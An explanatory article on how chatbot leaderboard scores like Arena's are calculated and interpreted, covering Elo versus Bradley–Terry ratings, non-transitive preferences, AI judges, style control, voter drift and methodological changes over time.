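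Boubdir and colleagues also warn that Elo ratings do not guarantee transitivity. In their simulations, the models had a definite order by design, and the calculation sometimes got it wrong. This does not show that real models lack a single order, a problem that would affect a Bradley–Terry fit as much as the chess rule.

### Why people still say "Elo"

By August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, had stopped calling the score "Elo". Its post *Does style matter?* uses "Arena Score" to mean the Bradley–Terry coefficients, "which we formerly called the Elo score".

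Others have kept the name "Elo". On 23 November 2026, IT之家 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had entered the text board in third place with "ELO 1513", and explained in a note that Arena calculates most of its rankings by ELO. Artificial Analysis and Scale AI also use the word for their own leaderboards.

Calling a chatbot's score an Elo rating is defensible in a loose sense. "Elo" can refer to the 400-point scale and its formula for predicting results, or to the rule for updating ratings after each game. Arena kept the scale and formula but dropped the updating rule. Chiang, Li and colleagues described the new method as the maximum-likelihood estimate of "the underlying Elo model", with the chances of winning held fixed. The name has probably lasted because it is shorter than "Bradley–Terry coefficient" and already familiar to many readers.

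### What the chess name gets right and wrong

A reader who knows some chess can tell from the name "Elo" that a chatbot's score is relative to its competitors and that the gap between two scores predicts how the two chatbots will do against each other. Such a reader is less likely to treat 1,527 as a mark out of some maximum. "Arena Score" is a more accurate name, but a newcomer can't infer either fact from it.

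The name also suggests that a score follows changes in performance over time, as a chess player's rating does. A chess player who loses 14 points has had a bad tournament. IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5.2, on its "xHigh" setting, had fallen 14 points in a week to 1,824 on Arena's board for building websites. But that score came from only 2,042 votes and had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the fall could easily have come from a better estimate of a model that hadn't changed.

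Chess ratings are also tied to titles and familiar skill levels. In Elo's categories, most grandmasters are above 2400, and someone between 1400 and 1600 is a "Class C" amateur. Arena's top chatbot, at 1,527, would be in Class C, but the comparison is meaningless because no human players take part in Arena's comparisons. (In programming contests, some models have received ratings on a human scale.) Still, a reader who half remembers that 1500 is a modest chess rating and 2700 is world class could conclude that the best chatbots are mediocre, or that they have another 1,200 points to go.

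In a chess club, an "Elo" of 1,500 gives a fair idea of what sort of game to expect. The same number doesn't refer to a known standard across chatbot leaderboards, and even within Arena, scores from different boards can't be compared.

Chess and Arena also differ in what counts as a win. The rules of chess settle who won, regardless of playing style. On Arena, the voter's preference is the result. Elo thought his system could apply to any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs, and the arithmetic works equally well for votes. But a chess rating measures success at a task with a fixed goal, while a chatbot's rating also depends on what the voters like.

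## Is there one order of models for a rating to report?

A Bradley–Terry fit puts every model in a single order, even if the voters' preferences don't have one. A single order seems to be a good approximation for the combined votes of all Arena's visitors. But it can be a poor guide to what people prefer in a particular language, and it changes when the calculation adjusts for the length and amount of formatting of the answers.

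### What a rating assumes

Saying that one model "tends to beat" another can mean several things, so statisticians define transitivity more exactly. Suppose A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half of its comparisons with C. Weak stochastic transitivity ("stochastic" means involving chance) requires only that A also wins at least half of its comparisons with C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as both A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C. The strong condition reflects the idea that a better model should get a better result against any opponent.

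Additivity is stricter still. It requires the A–C gap on the rating scale to equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C in 75%. The conditions then allow different results for A against C:

| Condition | A's share of the votes against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 75% |
| Additivity | Exactly 90% |

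A Bradley–Terry rating gives each model only one number, and adding the gaps between ratings multiplies the odds. If A wins 75% of votes against B, and B wins 75% against C, the odds in each matchup are 3 to 1. Ratings that match both results must therefore predict odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a 90% share, whatever voters actually do.

Voters might prefer A to B, B to C and A to C in 75% of comparisons each. These preferences would satisfy strong transitivity. But with equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit would predict 68% for A against B, 68% for B against C and 82% for A against C. The fit would order the models correctly but get each percentage wrong by about 7 points.

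*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact test for additivity. For any three competitors, it multiplies the odds of A against B, B against C, and C against A. Ratings can reproduce all the results only if the product is 1 for every trio. In the additive case above, the product is 3 × 3 × 1/9, which is 1. If A beats C only 75% of the time, the product is 3 × 3 × 1/3, which is 3.

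### Cycles and copies

Now suppose that A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. This breaks even weak transitivity, so any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of these results. Each model wins 60% against one opponent and 40% against the other. If each pair has the same number of votes, the fit therefore gives all three equal ratings and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. More votes would reduce the reported uncertainty in those ratings but would not correct the predictions.

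Balduzzi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind describe a real cycle among three programs that play the board game Go: two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a "value" network and the other a "policy" network, and a rival program called Zen. They fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, including these three, and also tried multidimensional Elo, which gives each program two extra numbers that can represent rock-paper-scissors patterns.

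| First program against second | Actual wins | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The ordinary ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. The extra numbers corrected both mistakes, but they don't produce a ranking, because these three programs can't be put in order.

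Cycles also make ratings depend on which other models are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a competitor's rating rises if someone adds copies of an opponent that it beats. If an exact copy of B joins the 60% cycle and every pair meets equally often, A beats two opponents and C loses to two. The fit then puts A about 35 points above C, although C still beats A in 60% of their comparisons. If the results were additive, adding a copy of B would not change the ratings.

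This matters for AI leaderboards because companies often enter several versions of the same model. For example, the 52 models in a set of Arena votes from 2025 included three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. It scores each competitor against a mix of opponents from the equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to choose the stronger competitor. Copies share a single weight in the mix, so adding more has no effect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a method may assess AI systems on only a few tasks, even when results from many more are available. It also states that people can still manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies.

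### Clear orders that ratings get wrong

Ratings can also misorder competitors that do have a clear order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games where this happens. In one, A beats each of the others 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the only player favored against both others, so the order should be A, B, C.

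If all the pairs meet equally often, however, the fit puts B about 63 points above A. B's average score is 67.5%, because it usually beats C, while A's is only 55%. The ratings then predict that B will beat A 59% of the time, but it wins only 45%. The game is weakly transitive, but it is not strongly transitive because A does worse against C than B does.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) explain this in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* by proving that, when every pair is equally likely to meet and data is plentiful, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks competitors by their average win rate. This ranking is always the true order under strong transitivity, but it may not be under weak transitivity.

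Uneven matchmaking can make ratings rank players in the wrong order even when strong transitivity holds. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players, A to E, in order of strength. B would beat C 60% of the time, but they never play each other. C plays only E, the weakest player, and wins 99% of the time. B is linked to E through D, whom B beats 70% of the time and who beats E only 51% of the time. On a 400-point scale, the fitted ratings put C more than 600 points above B. When the researchers simulated 10,000 games and calculated margins of error by Arena's method, the margins for B and C did not come close to overlapping, even though B is the stronger player.

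Arena also matches models unevenly. Tang and colleagues found that it tended to pair models of similar strength. According to LMSYS, the ranking calculation reweights the votes to allow for uneven sampling, which stops popular pairings from dominating the fit. But reweighting can't supply results for pairs without votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* analysed Arena data from September 2024, in which only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had any votes.

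### How well the model fits human votes

Whether these problems matter in practice depends on how far real votes depart from additivity. Tang and colleagues tested this on 1,493,621 Arena votes covering 129 models. They used half the votes to learn adjustments for particular pairings, which could represent a cycle, and then checked whether these improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the adjustments should have helped no more than chance.

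The adjustments helped, and the probability of so large an improvement by chance was about 1 in 1,000. A further test, designed to allow for Arena's matchmaking, rejected the model even more firmly. Strictly speaking, Arena's votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

However, a test with 1.5 million votes can detect a very small departure. The researchers also measured how well different systems predicted each vote from the earlier ones. They used a standard measure of error, on which lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693. On the Arena votes, ordinary Elo scored 0.6607, a multidimensional version scored 0.6611, and a system that tracked a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619. The two more flexible systems could represent cycles, but they did not predict the votes better than ordinary Elo.

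Lack of data doesn't seem to be the reason, since the average model had about 23,000 votes. Even when Tang and colleagues fitted the ordinary and multidimensional rating models to all the votes at once, the two were almost equally accurate. But for Hearthstone, a card game in which they compared 27 types of deck, the flexible systems did predict better than Elo. Arena's votes seem to contain much less of this structure, or at least less that helps with prediction.

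*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fits 30 variants of the standard models to about 1.37 million votes, including variants that treat ties as a separate outcome and variants that allow the results of some models to be related. In a comparison of 12 of these variants, the top models keep much the same ranks, while lower ranks change more. This suggests that the choice of formula has little effect on the top ranks, but it is little evidence that a single order exists, because every variant ranks each model by one average score.

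### AI judges

Many leaderboards save money by using a language model as the judge, and researchers can test such a judge on every pair of models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models and the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores models by their win rate against a fixed opponent. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

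They first looked at groups of three models and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share was 4.0% when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% regardless of the models, not much better than the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences changed when the answers swapped places.

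Position bias did not fully explain the cycles, because GPT-4 Turbo also produced them on instructions where swapping the answers made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles, and so did letting it declare ties.

Most of this disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. They found no cycles among the 20 models, but they did find departures from additivity. As a contestant, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Additivity would therefore give GPT-4 Turbo 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a difference of 33 points on a 400-point scale. Because of such differences, rankings based on a single fixed opponent depended on which opponent the researchers chose, and only a fifth of the models kept the same rank with every opponent.

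These results show that inconsistent individual judgments can produce a fairly consistent ranking. They don't carry over directly to Arena, where people cast the votes and each vote is usually on a different prompt.

### Different voters, different orders

Voters who are each perfectly consistent can also produce a cycle as a group. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is the voting paradox, which the French mathematician Condorcet formalised in the eighteenth century.

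A single language model may behave like such a crowd. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of jokes, pairs of people in moral dilemmas, pairs of cities by population and pairs of isotopes by half-life. The choices violated strong transitivity more than random variation around one order could explain, and a mixture of several consistent orders often predicted them better. For city populations, a single order was enough to describe Gemma 3 12B's choices, while OLMo 3 7B's required the equivalent of almost five. If AI judges also switch between standards, that could explain some of the cycles that Xu and colleagues found.

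Disagreement between voters can make ratings misleading even without creating a cycle. If half of voters prefer A to B nine times out of ten and the other half prefer B to A just as often, the two models get equal ratings. A reader might conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter, even though every voter strongly prefers one of them.

#### Languages

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that this is happening on Arena. They analysed 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 more to subsets grouped by language, language family, kind of task or a combination of these.

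Each of the top five models in the overall ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places across the language families. xAI's Grok 4 was third overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. Ratings were much more spread out within languages than in groups that the researchers formed at random or by the hour of the vote. In rankings for particular kinds of task, with all languages combined, the spread was closer to that of the overall ranking.

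Moondra and colleagues go further and call the overall ranking "largely misleading", but several of their arguments for this are weaker than they look:

- They report that 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out, because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. If the better model in every pair won by 64 votes to 36, then 72 votes in every 100 would cancel, even if all voters shared the same tastes and the Bradley–Terry model fitted perfectly.
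- They say that the 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's site in May 2026 gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning. That figure uses base *e*. On Arena's base-10 scale, it is 57%.
- They judge each group's ranking by how well it fits the same votes that produced it, and some groups have as few as 50 votes. With 52 models to place, a fit to 50 votes can match many of them by luck. A fairer test would fit the ranking to half of a group's votes and predict the other half.
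- They report that a set of five rankings "covers" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gives the winner a high enough probability. By that standard, a ranking with large gaps and the same ranking turned upside down would together cover nearly every vote, without helping anyone to predict one.

The basic finding that language matters is still plausible, and the comparison with random groups supports it. A company choosing a chatbot for Arabic-speaking customers should look for a ranking based on Arabic votes, if there are enough of them. Most specific ranks for small languages are probably too uncertain to rely on.

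#### Style

Voters can also care about more than one quality in the same answer. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine one model that gives accurate but terse answers and another that is less accurate but writes long, attractively formatted ones. On the question of which is better, they write that "the answer is not one dimensional".

To address this, LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024. It adds four measurements to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The software estimates how much each measurement affects the vote together with the models' strengths. The ratings then describe how the models would compare if their answers matched in these respects.

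Suppose model A gets 60% of the votes against model B, and A's answers are always twice as long. If doubling the length wins 60% of the votes between otherwise equal models, the calculation attributes A's whole lead to length and rates the two models equally. It measures length differences in proportion to the total length, so 20 extra tokens (pieces of words) count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

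Length had the largest estimated effect, eight times that of lists, which came second. The adjustment changed the ranks of several well-known models. In the table below, models can share a rank.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
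| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first on the main board, and two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed joint second. The largest falls were among small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but in its own figures the model kept the same place across all prompts and rose one place on hard ones.

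Adjusting the ranking could remove credit that a model deserves along with the bias, because length and quality may go together, for example when a longer answer explains its reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that randomised trials would help. The method also assumes that length has the same effect on every vote, although length presumably matters differently to someone who wants a quick fact and someone who wants an essay plan. Some readers want the formatting, and the unadjusted ranking may be more useful to them.

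### Where one order is good enough

A single rating can be a useful summary even if no single order fits every voter. With balanced comparisons, the ratings put models in the order of their average win rates, and this order exists whether or not there are cycles. The top-rated model is the one that would do best with a randomly chosen visitor against a randomly chosen opponent from the table. A business that serves a broad public and can offer only one chatbot may want to know which model that is.

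Combining many pairings can also make a ranking more reliable. Xu and colleagues had an AI judge compare every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. Their ranking agreed better with Arena's human votes than AlpacaEval's did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% compared with 95.0% when both were adjusted for length.

A discrepancy like the 33 points that Xu and colleagues found would hardly affect a 200-point lead, but it could easily reverse a 7-point one. Gemini 4 Carbon's position at the top of the November 2026 table therefore doesn't establish that voters prefer it to the runner-up in direct comparisons. The votes from those comparisons would be better evidence, if there are enough of them.

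## Does the same score mean the same thing a year later?

Suppose a model's Arena score was 1,450 in November 2025 and 1,435 a year later. At least four kinds of change could explain the missing 15 points:

- The company may have altered the model that it offers under that name.
- The voters may have started to judge answers differently.
- Visitors may have started to ask different questions.
- Arena may have added or retired other models, moved the anchor, or changed how it filters and weights votes.

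Only the first would mean that the model itself had got worse. All four have happened on Arena since 2023, and they seem to have changed the order of the models less than their scores.

### A new model under an old name

As early as 2023, a single Arena entry for GPT-4 covered two different versions of the model. In March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI tends to change the model behind the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" without warning. Arena now dates many of its entries, so the row "ChatGPT-4o Latest (20250326)" in its November 2026 table refers to a single version.

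A model name without a date can later refer to a different version. According to Arena's changelog, an older version of xAI's image generator, grok-imagine-image, got a date in its name on 2 March 2026, and the latest version took the undated name. A chart of "grok-imagine-image" scores that spans that day would show two models as one line. A score can also be recalculated from different votes under the same name. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

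Outside Arena, researchers can look for hidden changes by repeating questions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected chatbots' answers to a fixed set of questions twice a day. A gradual drift in the answers might come from changes in public knowledge and sentiment, so a sudden jump in a chatbot's daily average is better evidence that the company has changed the model or another part of the system.

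### Voters became harder to please

People have complained that almost every well-known chatbot "got dumber". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the people had changed instead. They took Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 blind votes in which both models were fixed, meaning they were either open-weight models or dated versions that companies publish as unchanging. They then compared votes on the same pair of models in different months. Since neither model had changed, any trend had to come from the voters, their questions or the website.

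For the same pair, the share of people voting "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large relative to the average share of 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Most of the votes date from 2024, when the pattern was clearest:

| Outcome for the same pair, January to August 2024 | Average | Change per month |
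|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.2% | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 points |
| One answer wins | 63.5% | −1.96 points |
| Stronger model's share of the votes with a winner | 66.5% | 0.00 points |

Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they chose one, they chose the stronger model's answer just as often in August as in January. The estimate in the last row is fairly precise. Over about seven months of data, the stronger model's share could plausibly have moved by up to 2 points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

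Harder questions could also produce more rejections. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only easy English prompts with no follow-up, and still found a rise of 1.30 points a month. The rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month across 28 versions of the analysis, which accounted for prompts, changes to the website and how companies served the models.

A change in who was voting doesn't explain it either. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. New voters also started with higher standards. Someone casting a first vote in August 2024 was about 12 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than a first-time voter in May 2023 judging the same pair.

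The data identify voters by internet address, which several people may share, and don't include the text of the prompts, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. The votes also don't show whether people wanted better answers or had become quicker to spot mistakes. The claim that the change lies mostly in the voters still looks well supported, because the change appears within the same voters and on every kind of pair the researchers examined.

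#### Why choices held up better than verdicts

A person who votes "both are bad" has to judge the answers against some standard of what a chatbot should be able to do, and that standard seems to rise as chatbots improve. Choosing between two answers on the same screen doesn't require one. Psychologists have long found that comparisons are more stable than absolute judgments for this reason.

An absolute measure can therefore hide a great deal of progress. A typical model from August 2024 would have had an expected score of about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all Arena comparisons in May 2023 and in 20.6% in August 2024, including comparisons with models that could change. Someone who tracked only this figure would conclude that chatbots had made no progress in those 15 months.

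The finding about choices is less reassuring for 2023. During the first months of the data, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9 points below its starting level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Few people voted in those months, and only on a small set of early models, so it is hard to say what caused the fall.

The gap between two models' ratings may change even when people's preferences between them don't. Arena's older code counts "both are bad" as a tie, and ties pull ratings together. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 70% of all votes pick a winner, its expected score is 61.7% and its lead is 83 rating points. If voters become harder to please and only 56% of votes pick a winner, the lead shrinks to 66 points, even though the stronger model still wins two-thirds of those votes. Chen and colleagues found a drop of about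 that size, 14 percentage points, in the share of votes that pick a winner in 2024. Their result is therefore good evidence that the order of models lasts, but weaker evidence that the size of a gap does.

### The questions changed too

A new version of the Arena website, launched on 27 May 2025, changed the prompts that models received. After voting, visitors could now continue the conversation with a new pair of models, both of which received the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation. In a post accompanying the release of 140,000 conversations, LMArena (2025) reported that about 30% of votes came from these later rounds and that one visitor had continued for 118 rounds.

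Counting the later rounds lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's o4-mini, and noticeably raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answers had also come from Gemini models. In May, the scores began to include a task that Gemini was less good at, continuing a conversation that a different model had started, so the drop doesn't mean that Gemini had got worse.

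The same post shows that a change in how prompts are labelled can easily look like a change in what visitors ask. Visitors seemed to be sending far fewer prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. Most of the drop occurred because LMArena switched to a different language model to sort prompts into categories, and the new one was stricter about what counted as instruction following. The post also reports a substantial rise in hard prompts and coding prompts, which would tend to favour models that are good at them.

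### New methods under the same name

Arena has logged its changes of method only since July 2025, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy page. These are the main ones to affect the text board since then, as described in the changelog from Arena:

| Date | Change | Effect that Arena reports |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Limits on repeated prompts, and removal of chats in which users try to find out which model they are talking to | The first removes about 10% of votes and the second less than 4% |
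| 23 July 2025 | More weight for rarely seen pairings, and a new formula for margins of error | Wider margins and more tied ranks |
| 17 September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns | Better data, with no figures given |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters | Minimal changes in rank, but larger shifts in score where votes are few |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from ordinary chats that turn into comparisons | Narrower margins and slight shifts in score |

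These changes all seem sensible, and two models in the same table have usually gone through the same procedure. But a reader who compares today's table with a screenshot or news story from before one of these dates is comparing scores calculated in different ways, and a column still headed "Score" doesn't show the change.

The July 2025 change also widened the margins of error, although no data was lost. The margins widened because the reweighting made the scores depend more on pairings with few votes. The new formula for the margins had little effect, since it gave almost the same results as the old method, which recalculated the table many times from random samples of votes. A reader who compared the tables from before and after might have thought that the leading models had moved closer together, when Arena had only become less certain about the gaps between their scores.

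The effect of the May 2026 change is harder to predict. In the new kind of comparison, Arena discards the vote if the visitor skips the choice, so every vote that counts has a winner. Ties pull ratings together, so excluding them should push ratings apart. In the example above, the stronger model won two-thirds of the votes that had a winner, and a fit to those votes alone would give it a lead of 120 points instead of 83 or 66. The effect on the table is presumably much smaller, since the new votes are only part of the total.

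#### When style control became the default

LMSYS introduced style control, the adjustment for answer length and formatting, as an optional view on 28 August 2024. It later became the default, but the changelog doesn't record when. The switch had probably happened by 26 August 2025, when Arena wrote that the search board would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied how style affects search answers. That statement makes sense only if other boards already applied the adjustment by default.

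The changelog doesn't record how far the switch moved scores, either. Some models had moved a long way when LMSYS first tried style control. A reader can now measure the effect for any date on which both versions exist, because Arena's release of its complete leaderboard history includes separate tables with and without style control for its text, vision, search and document boards. Anyone who plots the text scores over several years should use the same version throughout.

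#### A moving anchor can look like a moving field

Arena also has to keep the zero point of its scale fixed from one table to the next. In its July 2025 analysis, LMArena set the score of Mixtral 8x7B, a model from 2023, at 1,114 and calculated every other score relative to it. Mixtral is a better anchor than a commercial model that might change, because its weights are public and fixed.

But voters can still change their opinion of the anchor, Mixtral. Suppose people start asking harder questions and Mixtral, a weak model, does 20 points worse against every other model than it used to. The table would still show Mixtral at 1,114, and every other model would gain 20 points without having improved.

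### Thin links between old and new models

Arena's policy page says that it may take a model out of circulation when the public can no longer use it, when there is a newer one in the same series, or when several companies offer models that are both better and cheaper. This is understandable, since few visitors want to judge bad answers from 2023. Arena still counts the old votes, and retired models can stay in the table, but there are then few opportunities for newer models to be compared directly with older ones.

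Suppose models A and B were on the site in the first year and models C and D in the second. Voters compared A with B 10,000 times and C with D 10,000 times. B and C overlapped for only a few days, and C won 30 of their 50 comparisons.

The gaps between A and B and between C and D then each have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. C's 30 wins out of 50 against B put it about 70 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 98 points. Every comparison between the two years depends on those 50 votes, so the gap between A and D is just as uncertain. If two of the voters had chosen B instead of C, both newer models would have dropped by 28 points relative to both older ones. Another million votes on C and D wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, and neither would giving the 50 votes more weight, because they would be just as subject to chance.

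The real table has hundreds of models and many overlapping chains between old and new ones, so its links are much stronger than this. But direct links across long periods are still rare. Of the 2,231 pairs of fixed models that Chen and colleagues studied, only 14 had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Pairs with votes spread over at least six months supplied less than 3% of the total. Chen and colleagues cite earlier critics of Arena, who argued that old comparisons stop representing current performance as models are retired and prompts change.

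Comparing Vicuna 13B, the first leader, with Gemini 4 Carbon, the latest, is an extreme case. Even within the November 2026 table, the gap between their scores is probably the sum of many smaller gaps between intermediate models, and the votes behind each one reflect what users asked and preferred at the time.

### What happened in chess

Chess ratings have had the same problem for much longer. Bobby Fischer's rating was 2785 when he became world champion in 1972, and Magnus Carlsen's reached 2882 in 2014. The formula converts that 97-point gap into an expected score of 64% for Carlsen, but the two men earned their ratings against different opponents. Their ratings are connected only through a long chain of players whose careers overlapped, and the general level of ratings could have drifted over those decades.

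The chess rule for updating ratings can easily cause such drift. If two players have the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses. Suppose a teenager joins with a rating of 1400, improves to 1900 and then quits. The extra 500 points came from opponents, who now have lower ratings although they play as well as before, an effect called rating deflation. If the teenager instead drops to 1200 before quitting, the other players keep the 200 lost points, and ratings inflate. Which effect is larger depends on who joins, who leaves and how each newcomer gets a first rating.

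Chess players have argued for decades about whether today's high ratings are inflated. In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth tried to settle the matter by having strong chess programs assess the moves in many tournament games. They then compared the players' ratings with the quality of their moves rather than with their results. They found little or no inflation since the 1970s, so a given rating had corresponded to about the same quality of play throughout. This doesn't settle who had more talent, since modern players can draw on everything learned about chess since Fischer. Elo had made the same point about comparisons with Morphy.

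FIDE, the world chess federation, decided that deflation among lower-rated players had become serious enough to correct. In March 2024 it raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000. A player rated 1500 went up to 1700 and one rated 1600 went up to 1760, without either playing a game. The adjustment also narrowed the gap between those two players from 100 points to 60, which lowered the stronger one's expected score against the other from 64% to 59%.

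A Bradley–Terry fit with a fixed anchor avoids the drift caused by players joining and later leaving with points they took from others. But both systems mainly compare contemporaries, and we need a fixed standard outside the ratings to tell whether the level has moved. Regan and Haworth could use chess programs for this because a move that was good in 1972 is still good today. There's no equally settled way to assess an answer to an everyday question.

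### Keeping something fixed

A chatbot can be stored and brought back years later exactly as it was, unlike a chess player such as the Fischer of 1972.

Chen and colleagues used 18 such fixed models, each with at least 10,000 votes, to remove the drift in "both are bad" votes. The rejection rate rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked only its own model would have concluded in nearly every case that the model was getting worse.

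For each model, the researchers then measured how much rejections had risen over the same months on pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that rise. For example, if rejections rose from 15% to 22% on pairs that included a model and by 6 points on pairs that didn't, only 1 point would be left to explain. The correction removed most of the drift, reducing the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

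The researchers suggest keeping a set of fixed models in the comparisons and publishing the corrected figure next to the raw one. The raw figure is still useful because, if people's needs really have grown, a company would want to know that its old model no longer satisfies them.

Some leaderboards have built fixed references into the score itself. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, describe a test of translation between Japanese and English that compares each new model with the same 20 models on 70 texts, for 1,400 comparisons in all. The calculation includes only the new model and those 20, so the arrival of other models can't change its score. The set has a version number, like software. Small corrections leave scores comparable, while a new major version means that readers should not compare old scores with new ones. (Lin and Lensenmayer contrast their method with Arena's ratings,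 which they say depend on the order of the votes. That has not been true since December 2023.)

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Game Arena, where language models play chess, poker and other games against each other. When new models join, the operators hold the average rating of a set of unchanged models constant. Averaging several models is safer than using a single anchor because one model's odd results affect the scale less. If a company changes the software through which its model plays, the operators treat the model with its new software as a new entrant.

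A fixed reference becomes less useful, however, once a new model wins nearly all its comparisons with the old ones, because its score then depends mostly on a few losses. Against a single opponent, winning 99% of comparisons instead of 98% adds 122 points, but in 1,400 comparisons the difference is only 14 losses. JP-TL-Bench also depends on a fixed judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is itself one of the 20 reference models. Fixing the judge prevents drift but also preserves any biases it already had.

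### Does a falling curve show that a company weakened its model?

Many users suspect that companies launch a strong model, collect the good reviews and then quietly replace it with a cheaper version. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a website that charts Arena's scores over time, is meant to expose this "hidden nerfing" ("nerfing" is video-game slang for weakening something). It draws one line for each company's highest-rated flagship model and describes any fall between releases as degradation.

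Whether a model's score must fall as stronger models arrive depends on how the publisher fixes the scale, although critics of such charts often treat the fall as inevitable. Suppose the publisher sets the average at 1,000 and there are two models, scoring 950 and 1,050. A third model arrives that is 200 points better than the second. To keep the average at 1,000, the publisher has to lower the first two to 867 and 967, a fall of 83 points each. If the publisher had instead fixed the weakest model at 950, neither of the older scores would have moved. With a fixed anchor like Mixtral, new arrivals don't automatically lower the other scores, although they can shift them somewhat when the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model well.

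The other causes in this section better explain many drops in score. Gemini's scores dropped when Arena began to count later rounds of a conversation. A new filter, a change in weights or a different mix of prompts can lower one model's score and raise another's on the same day. With several thousand votes, a drop of a few points can also be due to chance.

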